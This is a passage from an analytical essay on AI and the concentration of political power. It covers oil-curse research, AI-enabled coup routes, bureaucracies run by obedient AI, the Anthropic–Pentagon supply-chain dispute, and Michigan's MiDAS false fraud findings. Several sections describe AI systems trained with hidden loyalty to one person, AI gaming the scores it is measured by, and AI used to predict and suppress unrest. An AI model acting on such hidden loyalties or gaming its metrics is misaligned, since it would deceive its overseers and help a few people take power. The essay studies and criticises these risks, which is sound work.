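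Andersen and Ross (2014) then reanalysed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* and found that the answer depended on the period. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil income became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it became democratic at more than twice the rate of countries with it. They propose that the pattern changed because in the 1970s governments nationalised the oil industry or forced better contracts on the few foreign companies that had until then taken most of the profit.

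If they are right, oil protects authoritarian governments mainly when the government gets the money. A tax on AI profits would give a government the same kind of income, so it could protect an authoritarian government too. Leaving the profits with the companies would avoid that problem, but they would then have more money to influence politics.

Later research has not settled the question. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, found no robust long-run effect of oil income on three measures of democracy. Bergougui and Murshed (2020) studied 100 developing countries from 1935 to 2014 and found signs of a harmful effect when they did not account for earlier institutions. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, point out that Indonesia and Mexico became democracies despite their oil, and that oil money arguably financed decades of democracy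 in Venezuela.

The narrower claim that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer has more support. Ross (2015) found robust evidence for it in a review of the research. Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, also accept it, although they say there is no consensus on whether oil harms democracy in general.

The evidence is mixed on whether easy revenue can bring down a democracy, according to Masi and Ricciuti's summary of earlier studies in *Oil discoveries and democracy*. Swenson and Schmoll conclude in *Ballots over Barrels* that oil has not fundamentally changed politics in Guyana, which recently found enormous reserves.

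Norway is the most encouraging case. VoxEU's *Norway's wealth* attributes its success largely to the fact that it was a full democracy long before it found oil. This probably did help, since voters and courts could already hold the government to account when the money arrived. But oil provides only about 30% of the state's revenue, so the state still needs its citizens' work and taxes. Norway's experience therefore cannot show whether good institutions would have been enough without that need. *Avoiding the resource curse?*, a history of the country's resource policy, finds it hard to say whether Norway has escaped the curse, because it still relies so much on oil and gas.

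### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, apply the oil comparison to AI. They think governments and companies invest in ordinary people because those people bring in taxes or profits, or can threaten those in power. Once AI produces most of the income, the financial reason disappears. Parents might still want human teachers for their children, but a government that never expects to tax those children's wages has less reason to pay for the school.

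They expect the effect to be stronger with AI than with oil. Someone has to drill the wells and guard the pipelines, and the oil may run out, which gives a country like Saudi Arabia a reason to develop other industries. AI could replace the workers and the guards, and it would not run out.

Drago and Laine also suggest watching where governments get their revenue for early signs of this change. In 2022, taxes on companies provided 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country, while Saudi Arabia got about 75% of its revenue from oil. A shift from the OECD pattern towards the Saudi one would be a warning sign. Anyone can check this every year, but the figures need careful interpretation, since company taxes could also rise because voters successfully demanded it.

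The comparison does not imply that most people would become poor. *Position* (2026), a proposal to tax AI according to how much text it processes, describes most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Drago and Laine are more careful, quoting Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies that were desperately poor in the 1970s and later had similar resource income per person. Deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea.

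Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers who face a credible threat of revolt spend more on welfare. In the bargaining rule, the danger of losing office can persuade a ruler to do so even when *λ* is low. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would protect people from a government with advanced AI, which could detect a revolt early and suppress it, or make concessions and withdraw them later. Omanis also got clinics and schools but not the power to replace the sultan. Their case looks a lot like the milder form of disempowerment, in which people live well but have little say in how they are governed.

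Two countries cannot prove a general rule. A commenter on the forum LessWrong raised this objection to another comparison in *The Intelligence Curse*, between Norway and Congo, which differ in too many ways to attribute their different outcomes to institutions alone. Oman and Equatorial Guinea make a better pair, but they differ in more than the threat of revolt.

### Pensioners, voters and owners

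Retired people do little paid work, yet governments in rich democracies are often afraid to upset them. Under Britain's "triple lock", the state pension normally rises each year by the highest of inflation, wage growth and 2.5%. Pensioners have this influence because they vote in large numbers and because many other people think they have earned their pensions.

Pensioners' political power is good evidence that a group can have influence without economic leverage. It is weaker evidence that an entire population could. The workers who pay for pensions have parents who receive them and expect to retire themselves. If hardly anyone worked, there would be no such group to support everyone else.

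But politicians would still need votes, whoever paid the taxes. Voters can remove a government that does not need them economically, as long as officials count the votes and the loser leaves office. So people who lose economic leverage do not automatically lose explicit control, and Kulveit and colleagues need a further reason to expect that they would.

They suggest that elections could continue but lose their effect, because ministers would rely on AI to draft laws and explain what existing laws mean, and citizens would struggle to follow or criticise the results. They also suggest that a government that needs people less would lose less by taking away their rights.

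The first seems more likely to happen gradually, since it doesn't require anyone to attack democracy. The second requires someone to decide to do it, and soldiers and officials to cooperate.

Legal rights can also protect people with little economic leverage, though slowly. Robodebt's victims had votes and rights throughout, but the scheme ran for years before a court case helped to end it.

People who no longer work could live on shares or other property. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would secure their influence, and they cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to industrial entrepreneurs despite its strong starting position. Owning the wrong assets is a danger when an economy changes quickly. Still, the aristocrats took generations to lose their power, and many stayed rich. If voters kept their rights for generations after losing their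 economic importance, they would have many elections to protect themselves.

### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks gradual scenarios leave out most of what people would do about them. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues consider only the feedback that makes matters worse and treat the public almost as onlookers. He points to the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and to the rioters who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Many workers threatened by AI are highly skilled, so they may be better at organising.

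He expects people whose livelihoods depend on AI to come into conflict with people it has displaced. He also doubts the whole world would follow the same path. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and China's Communist Party controls companies and public debate more tightly.

His term "social singularity" means a point when fear or hope about advanced AI changes society so much that it redirects AI's development before the expected breakthrough arrives. A rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. A forecast of disempowerment could instead prevent what it predicts, if enough people believe it and act.

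Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance but expect it to fail. They suggest that a state with advanced AI could predict unrest and stop it before it put pressure on anyone. Jedlička is right that they give little attention to the period before a state had such power, when strikes and elections could still change its course.

His historical examples give weaker support for optimism. The machine-breakers did not stop the machines, and he grants that their direct impact was often short-lived. He also accepts that a failed uprising can strengthen those in power for decades, and that the gradual scenario might continue for a long time before unrest interrupted it. His argument makes a smooth, unopposed decline less plausible but gives little reason to think the public would win.

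The bargaining rule suggests that the timing of resistance matters a lot. When *λ* is 0.4, people need to be just over 25% likely to withdraw their cooperation. If they wait until it is 0.2, they need to be more than 50% likely, and the government may by then have better tools for stopping them. Jedlička's hope therefore depends on people reacting early to a loss that may not yet have hurt most of them.

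### How much depends on AI replacing most work

Several of the premises already have some support. Companies replace workers when it is profitable, and they spend money to influence laws. The oil evidence gives qualified support to the idea that governments with other sources of income can more easily ignore their citizens, at least where those citizens never had much power.

Nothing so far shows that *λ* has fallen close to the levels at which people would lose their leverage. Labour still receives more than half of US business income.

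Research on how people use chatbots measures a different kind of disempowerment from the loss of political leverage. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines real use of language models and counts users as disempowered if, for example, they come away with a distorted picture of reality or make value judgements that are not authentically their own. It does not count simply deferring to a chatbot, which may do no harm. It treats the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues as a more permanent and structural kind of disempowerment.

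*Who's in Charge?* also predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. Companies would still need people at that stage, and those who kept their jobs might gain leverage, because each of them would be responsible for more output. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse shortly before AI can do all of them.

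If that model is right, rising wages would not be evidence against the hypothesis, and the early stages of disempowerment could look like good news. This makes the hypothesis hard to test in time to respond. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes and how much AI systems spend without supervision. Measuring leverage directly would also help, for instance by checking whether strikes succeed less often in industries that have automated more.

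The most serious claims depend on AI becoming much more capable. Household spending would lose its influence over production only if households had little income or AI-run businesses did most of their trade with one another. A government could do without its citizens only if machines could also collect its revenue, maintain its power stations and enforce its orders.

Even more would have to be true for the loss to be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people constantly delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the rules, and that disempowerment is permanent only if they have also lost every realistic way of regaining influence. As long as a government needs human technicians to keep its data centres running, those technicians can refuse to work. They might use that leverage on behalf of everyone else, or only to get a better deal for themselves.

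## What AI changes in the chain of command of a state

A government that no longer needs most people's work or taxes still needs somebody to carry out its orders. Tax inspectors have to open files, police officers make arrests, and soldiers turn out when a general calls them. Any of them can refuse, delay or warn a journalist, so a ruler has to consider this before giving an order.

### Refusals that mattered

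In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and put a right-wing official, Wolfgang Kapp, at the head of the German government. The elected ministers fled, and workers went on a general strike. Senior civil servants ignored Kapp's instructions, the central bank would not pay him without a valid signature, and he gave up after four days.

In August 1991, a group of Soviet leaders detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. They wanted special forces to storm the Russian parliament building, where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance. Officers of the KGB's Alpha unit refused, and the coup collapsed on its third day.

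Refusal does not always protect democracy. Kapp's troops entered Berlin partly because nearly all the senior officers the German defence minister consulted refused to fight them. One officer's refusal may also achieve nothing. General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing in 1989, but the Chinese government replaced him and used the army anyway.

Suppose a coup needs 20 units to obey, and each has a 10% chance of refusing, whatever the others do. The chance that all 20 obey is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12%. Now suppose 20 copies of one AI system replace the units, and that system also has a 10% chance of refusing. The copies will probably all decide the same way, so the chance that all 20 obey is close to 90%.

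Real soldiers do not decide independently, since one refusal can encourage others, and a coup may succeed even if several refuse. But copying one AI system across the chain of command removes a safeguard, that of having many different people in it. If that system reliably refused, though, all 20 units would stop at once.

### Three routes to a coup

In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence, so their report is mostly a forecast. They think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects are the most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup, and that one could happen even in an established democracy. They describe three routes to such a coup.

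The first danger is open loyalty to one leader. *AI-enabled coups* starts from the fact that even dictators rely on soldiers and civil servants. If a government replaces these people with AI systems that follow the instructions of whoever is in charge, the leader no longer has to persuade people to carry out orders. This could happen without anyone planning a coup. A ministry might make the change to save money, and the danger would appear only years later, under a different minister. Because the loyalty is open, parliament and the press could at least see the change coming.

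The second route is hidden loyalty. Someone with influence over an AI system's training could make it serve a particular person while it appears to work normally for everyone else. This would be harder to notice than a purge of the officer corps, because no officers would be removed. An army or the next government could buy such a system without knowing about the loyalty.

The third route is exclusive access to the strongest AI systems. A few senior people in a company or government could use them for planning, persuasion and cyber operations, and build up power until they could stage a coup. The state would not have to replace its soldiers first. This route works because nobody else has comparable tools, so a court or parliamentary committee may not understand what the group is doing until it is too late.

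The first route depends most on how far states automate. An army that uses AI for planning but still has human troops keeps much of the old check, and replacing the troops would take a long time and a lot of machinery. Persuasion and secrecy could work sooner, but the people using them would still need some human helpers, any of whom might reveal what they were doing.

### The appeal of officials who always obey

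Elected governments also have good reasons to want obedient officials. Australia's Robodebt scheme went ahead partly because a manager at one department misled officials at another about how it would work. An AI system that reported honestly and followed the law might have served the Cabinet better.

Dean Ball made the case for obedient AI in March 2025, shortly before he joined the White House, where he became the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. In a passage quoted in Farrell and Shalizi's Knight First Amendment Institute essay, he wrote that an executive's order loses some fidelity at every level of management, and that AI agents would remove those levels. A manager could then say "jump" and up to millions of agents would ask "how high?"

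If each of six levels in a chain of command carried out 90% of what it received, only about 53% of the leader's intention would be carried out. Ball noted that AI was arriving just as Republicans were promoting the theory of a "unitary executive", in which the president exercises the powers of the office absolutely. He thought AI might make this far more achievable by the end of Trump's term. Farrell and Shalizi add that Ball's politics are more complex than the passage suggests.

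The same essay discusses a less partisan version from Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Seb Krier (2025), who describe two designs. In one, a single vast system does all of a bureaucracy's tasks, many of them at once, so officials' limited attention no longer delays the work. In the other, separate AI agents weigh each case by stated factors, much as Weber's ideal officials would. That should make decisions more predictable, which would be welcome in places like the Miami immigration court, where so much depended on the judge.

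The three authors accept that this could make the state harder to understand, let it drift away from society's broader goals, and leave people with less freedom. Hammond has nonetheless written enthusiastically elsewhere about "DOGEmaxing", by which he means letting software take over much of the state while private forms of governance grow.

### What happened at DOGE

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Elon Musk led in early 2025, tried some of these ideas in rough form. It cut staff and used language models for open-ended work, including rewriting regulations. Wired reported that DOGE had put a college student in charge of that project. Shortly after the 2024 election, Farrell or Shalizi asked someone close to DOGE whether dismissing so many experts would harm national security. The person replied that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at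 nearly all mental work, would arrive in 2026 and eliminate most of those jobs anyway.

One of the best-documented cases comes from the Department of Veterans Affairs, which provides health care to former soldiers. In June 2025 the investigative news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of a program that a DOGE engineer had written to find contracts the department could cancel. The engineer, who had no background in health care, used a language model to assess whether the work in each contract was essential to patients, but his program gave the model only about the first 10,000 characters of the contract.

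The model marked more than 2,000 contracts for cancellation. It valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. ProPublica found that the department had since cancelled at least two dozen of the marked contracts, including one for maintaining a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research. The engineer said that staff vetted the results and that nobody should simply run his code and follow its output.

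The model did roughly what the engineer told it to. A better model that read the whole contract would have got the contract values right. Current models are much better than those of early 2025, so this episode is weak evidence about what AI can do now. But somebody would still have had to decide what counted as essential, and DOGE was getting rid of many of the people who knew.

DOGE also failed at its main aim of reducing federal spending. Musk had talked of cutting $2 trillion, but spending rose in the 2025 budget year. AI had little to do with this, because most federal spending goes on pensions, health care, defence and interest, which a president cannot cut much without Congress.

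### Choosing between goals that have no common measure

Farrell and Shalizi think it is wrong to picture bureaucracy as a machine for passing orders down, because officials also have to choose between conflicting goals. In the 1930s, for example, the US Work Projects Administration had to choose between spending to revive the economy and giving immediate help to the unemployed.

Suppose officials score two projects out of 10 on each goal. Project A gets 9 for immediate help and 3 for reviving the economy, while project B gets 5 and 8. If *w* is the weight on immediate help, then:

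score = *w* × immediate help + (1 − *w*) × economic revival

Project A wins if *w* is above 5/9, or about 56%, and project B wins if *w* is lower. Better data could improve the scores, but officials cannot derive *w* from data. Setting it is a political choice, and Farrell and Shalizi point out that such choices come up at every level of an administration, not only at the top.

A more capable agent might find a project that scores 9 and 8, which would make the choice unnecessary. It could also infer a leader's *w* from his past decisions. This weakens the reply as an argument about obedience, because a ruler needs only a system that applies the weight he prefers, correct or not. Farrell and Shalizi answer that Trump's goals are too chaotic and changeable to optimise. They also cite Alexander Hägele and colleagues (2026), who found that language models tend to become less coherent the longer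 they reason. Farrell and Shalizi think larger models will not readily solve this problem.

Even a consistent leader has no considered view on thousands of small decisions. An AI agent acting for the leader would have to guess, and the leader could check only a few of its guesses. But someone planning a coup has a much simpler aim: to take power and keep it. The argument about conflicting goals therefore gives strong reason to doubt the promise of neutral, efficient government, but much less reason to feel reassured about coups.

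Farrell and Shalizi also doubt that it is always harmful when lower levels fail to carry out part of an instruction. A local official may ignore a part that makes no sense in her district. In the six-level example, some of the missing 47% would be sabotage or laziness and some would be corrections of this kind, and a perfectly obedient system would remove both.

### Reports written to please the reader

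A leader also needs to know what is happening at lower levels of the state. Chinese provincial officials learned to manipulate the growth figures that party leaders judged them by. If the leaders rely on reports from a language model instead, Farrell and Shalizi expect the officials to manipulate what the model reads. They could, for instance, have their staff write internal documents that make them look good.

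People can also get the answer they want from an AI by rewording the question. The US under secretary of defense for research and engineering wants Pentagon staff to use AI agents to check proposed actions against the national defence strategy. An officer with a favourite project could keep rewording the proposal until the agent approved it.

Leaders sometimes create their own blind spots. Chinese developers train models such as DeepSeek to avoid direct answers about the Tiananmen Square massacre. That may suit the Communist Party in public, but officials who rely on a model that avoids awkward subjects could miss a problem they need to know about.

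More capable AI agents would help a central government catch crude lies, because they could compare a province's reported output with its electricity use, bank payments and satellite images. The province's officials might have capable agents too, and could use them to make false records consistent. Whichever side controls the original records would probably have the advantage.

This reply would be even weaker if AI replaced the subordinates as well as the people who check on them, because a program has no career to protect. But an AI system trained to raise a measured score may learn to raise it without doing the work the score is meant to measure.

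### What a frightened public hides

Rulers have even more trouble finding out what citizens think. A model that predicts unrest needs examples of what people say and do before they rebel. Yang (2026), whose work Farrell and Shalizi summarise, argues that authoritarian states suppress the behaviour that would supply those examples. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), whom they also cite, argue that such a state may come to depend on predictions from past data that do not fit the next crisis.

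False alarms are an even bigger problem in searches for plotters than in benefit checks, because plotters are so rare. If 5,000 people in a country of 50 million are planning a revolt, a system that catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will flag about 500,000 innocent people, or roughly 100 for every plotter. A cruel government may be willing to arrest them all, but the arrests could turn their relatives against it.

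A more capable system might need fewer examples of local revolts, because it could learn from those in other countries or from small changes in people's private behaviour. People who knew this would become more careful about what they wrote and whom they met. It is hard to say whether their caution would be enough to avoid detection.

Prediction matters most to a ruler when his troops might refuse to fire on a crowd, because he then has to stop the crowd from forming. With machines that always obey, he may not need to predict protests, since he could wait for one to start and then crush it. Solving the obedience problem would therefore make the information problem much less of a limit on him.

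Farrell and Shalizi make a "hesitant bet" that a bureaucracy with language models will be harder to control than either its critics fear or its supporters hope. This seems right for the systems governments use now. Their bet depends on AI continuing to have the weaknesses they describe, and they think any plausible successor to today's models will have them.

### A 23% chance that a few people take control

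*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. Forethought, the research group behind the earlier report on coups, published the estimate in its newsletter.

The figure assumes that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) arrives this century, and that developers solve the alignment problem, so that AI reliably does what the people controlling it intend. For someone who gives those two conditions together a 50% chance, this route adds about 11.5 percentage points to the total risk. The estimate leaves out the different disaster humanity might face if alignment failed.

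More than half of that risk comes from scenarios in which a president, prime minister or dictator is among those who take control. nonplus thinks the most likely routes are an authoritarian state pulling ahead of democratic ones in AI, or an elected leader joining forces with a top AI company. Company leaders acting without such a partner account for only about 8% of the risk, mainly because their own government could notice the threat and stop them.

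nonplus states openly that the numbers mix gut estimates with a simple model, which itself takes more detailed gut estimates as its input. The ranges are wide. The 23% is therefore best read as one informed person's opinion in a form that others can argue with. The ranking of the routes is probably more useful than the total, because it shows where a safeguard would do the most good.

Other researchers worry more about companies. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) argues that the leading AI company could gain unprecedented power, particularly if AI begins to speed up AI research. She notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another. But if research went ten times faster, a three-month lead would be worth 30 months of progress at the old speed. The two views differ mainly on whether a government would notice in time.

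### Refusal, records and rival systems

One remedy is to train AI to refuse unlawful orders, as soldiers in many countries must already do when an order is plainly illegal. But an order's legality can depend on facts the system doesn't have. An order to surround parliament, for example, could protect it from a mob or stop its members from voting. A system that refused too readily might also leave an elected government undefended, as German officers did in 1920. Before carrying out an order like the one to surround parliament, the system could require confirmation from someone outside the chain of command, such as a judge.

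An AI system's refusal helps only if the leader cannot retrain or replace it. Davidson and colleagues therefore want AI projects to make and enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share access to the strongest systems with several groups. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, oversee the leading projects more closely, and buy systems for critical work from several independent suppliers.

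Buying military AI systems from several suppliers restores some of the variety found among human soldiers. If an illegal order needs four different systems to obey, and each has an independent 50% chance of refusing, the chance that all four obey is about 6%. If the systems almost always made the same decision, that chance would be closer to 50%. Cotra expects developers to train military AI systems in broadly similar ways, so using four suppliers may offer much less protection than it would if the systems decided independently.

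A log of every instruction would help afterwards, provided that it recorded who gave each order, the leader could not delete every copy, and somebody independent read it. A department gave the Australian Ombudsman an untrue explanation of Robodebt, which he could have checked against a log of how the scheme began.

Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the coup report, suggested in an interview with the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi that several branches of government should have access to the best AI. A legislature could then examine the executive's plans with tools as good as the executive's own. Naam (2026), in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, goes further and wants AI to be widely available, with developers using one another's systems to check their own. Wide availability would make exclusive access harder to achieve but would also give more people dangerous capabilities. Naam says he would reconsider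 if he believed that one model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, refused the US military two uses of its AI. The company had a $200 million contract with the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) and, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, was the first leading developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. ASIS International's *Legal Report* dates the first contract to 2024 and its renewal to 2025, and describes two conditions, that the department not use the technology for fully autonomous lethal weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans.

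The department then demanded the right to "all lawful use", and Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that they would remove the company from the federal supply chain. On 3 March, Hegseth formally found that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk". The department ordered all Anthropic products removed from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in department work.

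Anthropic sued in two courts, because the government had used two different laws. The courts reached opposite results:

| | Federal district court in California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Free speech | The government had unlawfully retaliated against a critic | No violation |
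| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin observed that the department had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, as Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports. She thought this was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage.

The D.C. Circuit majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But it read the other law as covering what a supplier does to a product, whatever the motive, and it counted training a model to refuse certain tasks as manipulation. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version after deployment. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the judges found it enough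 that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She did not think the law allowed the government to blacklist a contractor for what she called "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

The department can therefore go on removing Claude and barring contractors from using it in defence work, although the ruling does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. On 13 October the company asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Former CIA director Leon Panetta supported the request (Foretek, *Catholic Scholars,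 Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, 2026). The government opposed it on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad significance.

Two days later, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a prediction, and the outcome was still open when he wrote.

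### Who may set the limits

The department holds that military contractors should not dictate how it uses what it buys. There is a good democratic argument for this, because voters can remove a president but not the head of a company. An army also needs to know that its software will work in the middle of an operation.

On the other side, a company that declines to sell for a certain purpose is not governing anyone, as long as the customer can buy elsewhere. The department could have ended the contract and bought from a rival. This argument is weaker if only one or two companies make the strongest systems, because their terms then work almost like law.

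Terms that allow "all lawful use" also protect people only as well as the law does. EFF's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) welcomes Judge Lin's ruling but argues that the larger problem is Congress, which has failed to pass privacy safeguards and left the public dependent on "the whims of private companies". A new chief executive, or a company short of money, could drop the two conditions without asking anyone.

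Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has said a single government could abuse AI as easily as a single company. He favours some kind of joint oversight by democratically elected governments. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* objects that the companies still decide whether to use any public input, and that nobody voted on whether to build the technology. Amodei has also said he would not yet give representative bodies a role in writing Claude's guiding principles, because legislation is so slow. The slowness is a real difficulty, but waiting leaves the decision with him.

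The D.C. Circuit majority's concern about training is reasonable, because a company that can train a model to refuse surveillance can also train it to do other things the buyer does not want. It could use the same power to give the model a hidden loyalty. But Anthropic told the department about its restrictions. A law could require suppliers to disclose every restriction and allow independent auditors to look for undisclosed ones.

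Congress has the best claim to decide which uses are forbidden, because its limits would bind the department whichever supplier it chose. A supplier's right to refuse would still be valuable as a second safeguard, because the head of government may be the person the limits have to stop. That right would not help if the head of government and the company worked together, which is one of the two largest routes in the Forethought estimate. In that case, a court or a legislative committee would need its own access to the system and its records.

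## What courts and individual rights can correct

A false debt notice can ruin someone long before the next election, and a parliament is unlikely to take up one person's case. But the recipient can appeal or sue. A judge can rule for her even if most voters have never heard of the problem, and can order the office that sent the notice to produce records it would not show her. However, a lawsuit usually starts with one person, while a faulty program can accuse tens of thousands.

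### What due process requires

Due process is the principle that a state must follow a fair procedure before it takes away someone's liberty or property. The leading U.S. case on welfare benefits is the Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). New York City gave welfare recipients seven days' notice, with reasons, before it stopped their payments, and let them object in writing to a senior official. They could argue their case in person before an independent hearing officer only after the payments had stopped.

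The Court ruled that this was too late, because a family without savings may have nothing to live on while it waits, which also makes it harder to fight the decision. Before the state cuts off welfare, it has to provide:

- timely notice that details the reasons
- a chance to present evidence and arguments orally, and to question hostile witnesses
- an impartial decision-maker who took no part in the original determination
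- a decision based only on the law and the evidence at the hearing, with reasons.

Recipients may bring a lawyer, but the state does not have to pay for one.

Robodebt's notices would have failed the first of these requirements, because people could not contest a calculation they could not see. Impartiality is harder to apply to software. If an official handles an appeal by running the same program again, the claimant has not had an independent decision, even though a new person has looked at the case.

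Justice Hugo Black dissented. He thought the judges were making law that the Constitution leaves to elected representatives, and he objected that the government would have to keep paying people it believed were ineligible. The majority accepted that the state would probably never recover some of this money, but considered the recipients' need more important.

In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court turned this weighing into a general test, and allowed the government to stop disability benefits before a hearing. Judges now consider what the person stands to lose, how far an extra safeguard would reduce the risk of error, and what it would cost the government. They do not do a literal calculation, but the idea is roughly that a safeguard is due when

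*r* × *H* > *c*

where *r* is the share of cases in which the safeguard prevents a wrongful loss, *H* is the harm of such a loss and *c* is the cost per case. Suppose a wrongful loss does $3,000 of harm and a hearing costs $200. If hearings prevent a wrongful loss in 2% of cases, each is worth only $60. If the software is so bad that they prevent one in half of all cases, each is worth $1,500. The judge therefore needs to know how often the software is wrong, and the office may be the only party with the data, if it has checked at all.

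### Michigan's false fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). Charette, in *Michigan’s MiDAS Unemployment System*, reports that the agency wanted to eliminate more than 400 jobs, about a third of its staff. When MiDAS flagged a claim, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. Certain answers, or a failure to reply, led automatically to a finding of fraud. The claimant then had 30 days to protest. The penalty was four times the amount in dispute, so a supposed overpayment of $1,000 became a debt of $5,000 before interest.

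In December 2014, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency accused Grant Bauserman of fraud and demanded $19,910, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). He protested on time, but the hearing office sent the case back to the agency, which took his tax refund the following June. In September 2015, the agency decided that he had been eligible all along, declared its earlier findings "null and void" and returned his money. He had used his rights correctly and still lost the money for months, which a hearing before the agency took it should prevent.

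The usual figure for MiDAS's error rate is 93%. It comes from a review of about 22,000 determinations, according to a summary of the Sixth Circuit's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), but Gilman, in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, applies it to all of the more than 40,000 people whom the software accused. Charette gives the results of a later and fuller review:

| How the agency decided | Cases | Share wrong |
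|---|---|---|
| By software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

Together, these percentages imply about 44,000 false findings in 62,784 cases, or 70%. WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) reports the same totals and that the people in this review had not appealed.

The lawsuit over nH Predict left open whether people who do not appeal mostly have weak cases. In Michigan, an office that treated a failure to appeal as an admission of fraud would have been wrong about 70% of the time. People who appealed were cleared even more often. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor found only 8% of fraud findings survived an appeal.

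### More than eight years to a settlement

The agency stopped making automated fraud findings in about August 2015, after staff told its director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, that the system was finding fraud too often. In September, the federal Department of Labor warned her that an automated system was not allowed to make such determinations. She replied that she could find no such limit in the rules. This account comes from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*.

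Bauserman and two others sued in 2015 on behalf of everyone in the same position. An appeals court threw out the case in 2017 because it thought they had sued too late. The Michigan Supreme Court revived it for two of the three in 2019. In July 2022 it ruled 4–3 that people could claim damages from the state for violations of their constitutional rights if no other adequate remedy existed. The courts had spent almost seven years deciding whether the claimants could sue, and had not yet ruled on whether the agency owed them anything.

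In October 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million, and a judge gave the settlement final approval in January 2024, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024).

The claimants' law firm says that more than 3,000 people could share the $20 million settlement (Pitt, McGehee, Palmer, Bonanni & Rivers' *Bauserman Class Action Settlement Granted Final Approval*), which averages less than $6,700 each before any legal fees. They are a small fraction of the roughly 40,000 people the agency says it wrongly accused (Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement*, 2023). Some of the others had never paid anything, and others had lost money too early to qualify. The settlement covered only people from whom the agency first collected on or after 9 March 2015, a cut-off that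 seems to reflect a six-month limit on such claims.

Besides the settlement, the agency refunded $20.8 million after its review. One of the claimants' lawyers told Bridge Michigan that everyone covered would recover more than 100% of their losses, with extra for those who had suffered a traumatic event. But a cheque in 2024 could not undo all the harm of the years in between. Charette reports that some people had gone bankrupt or lost their homes.

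In a separate federal case, claimants sought damages from officials personally. American officials generally have to pay damages only if they broke "clearly established" law. In 2019 the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan, thought the claimants might meet this standard, because *Goldberg* had long required a hearing before the state stopped welfare, and using a computer did not change that.

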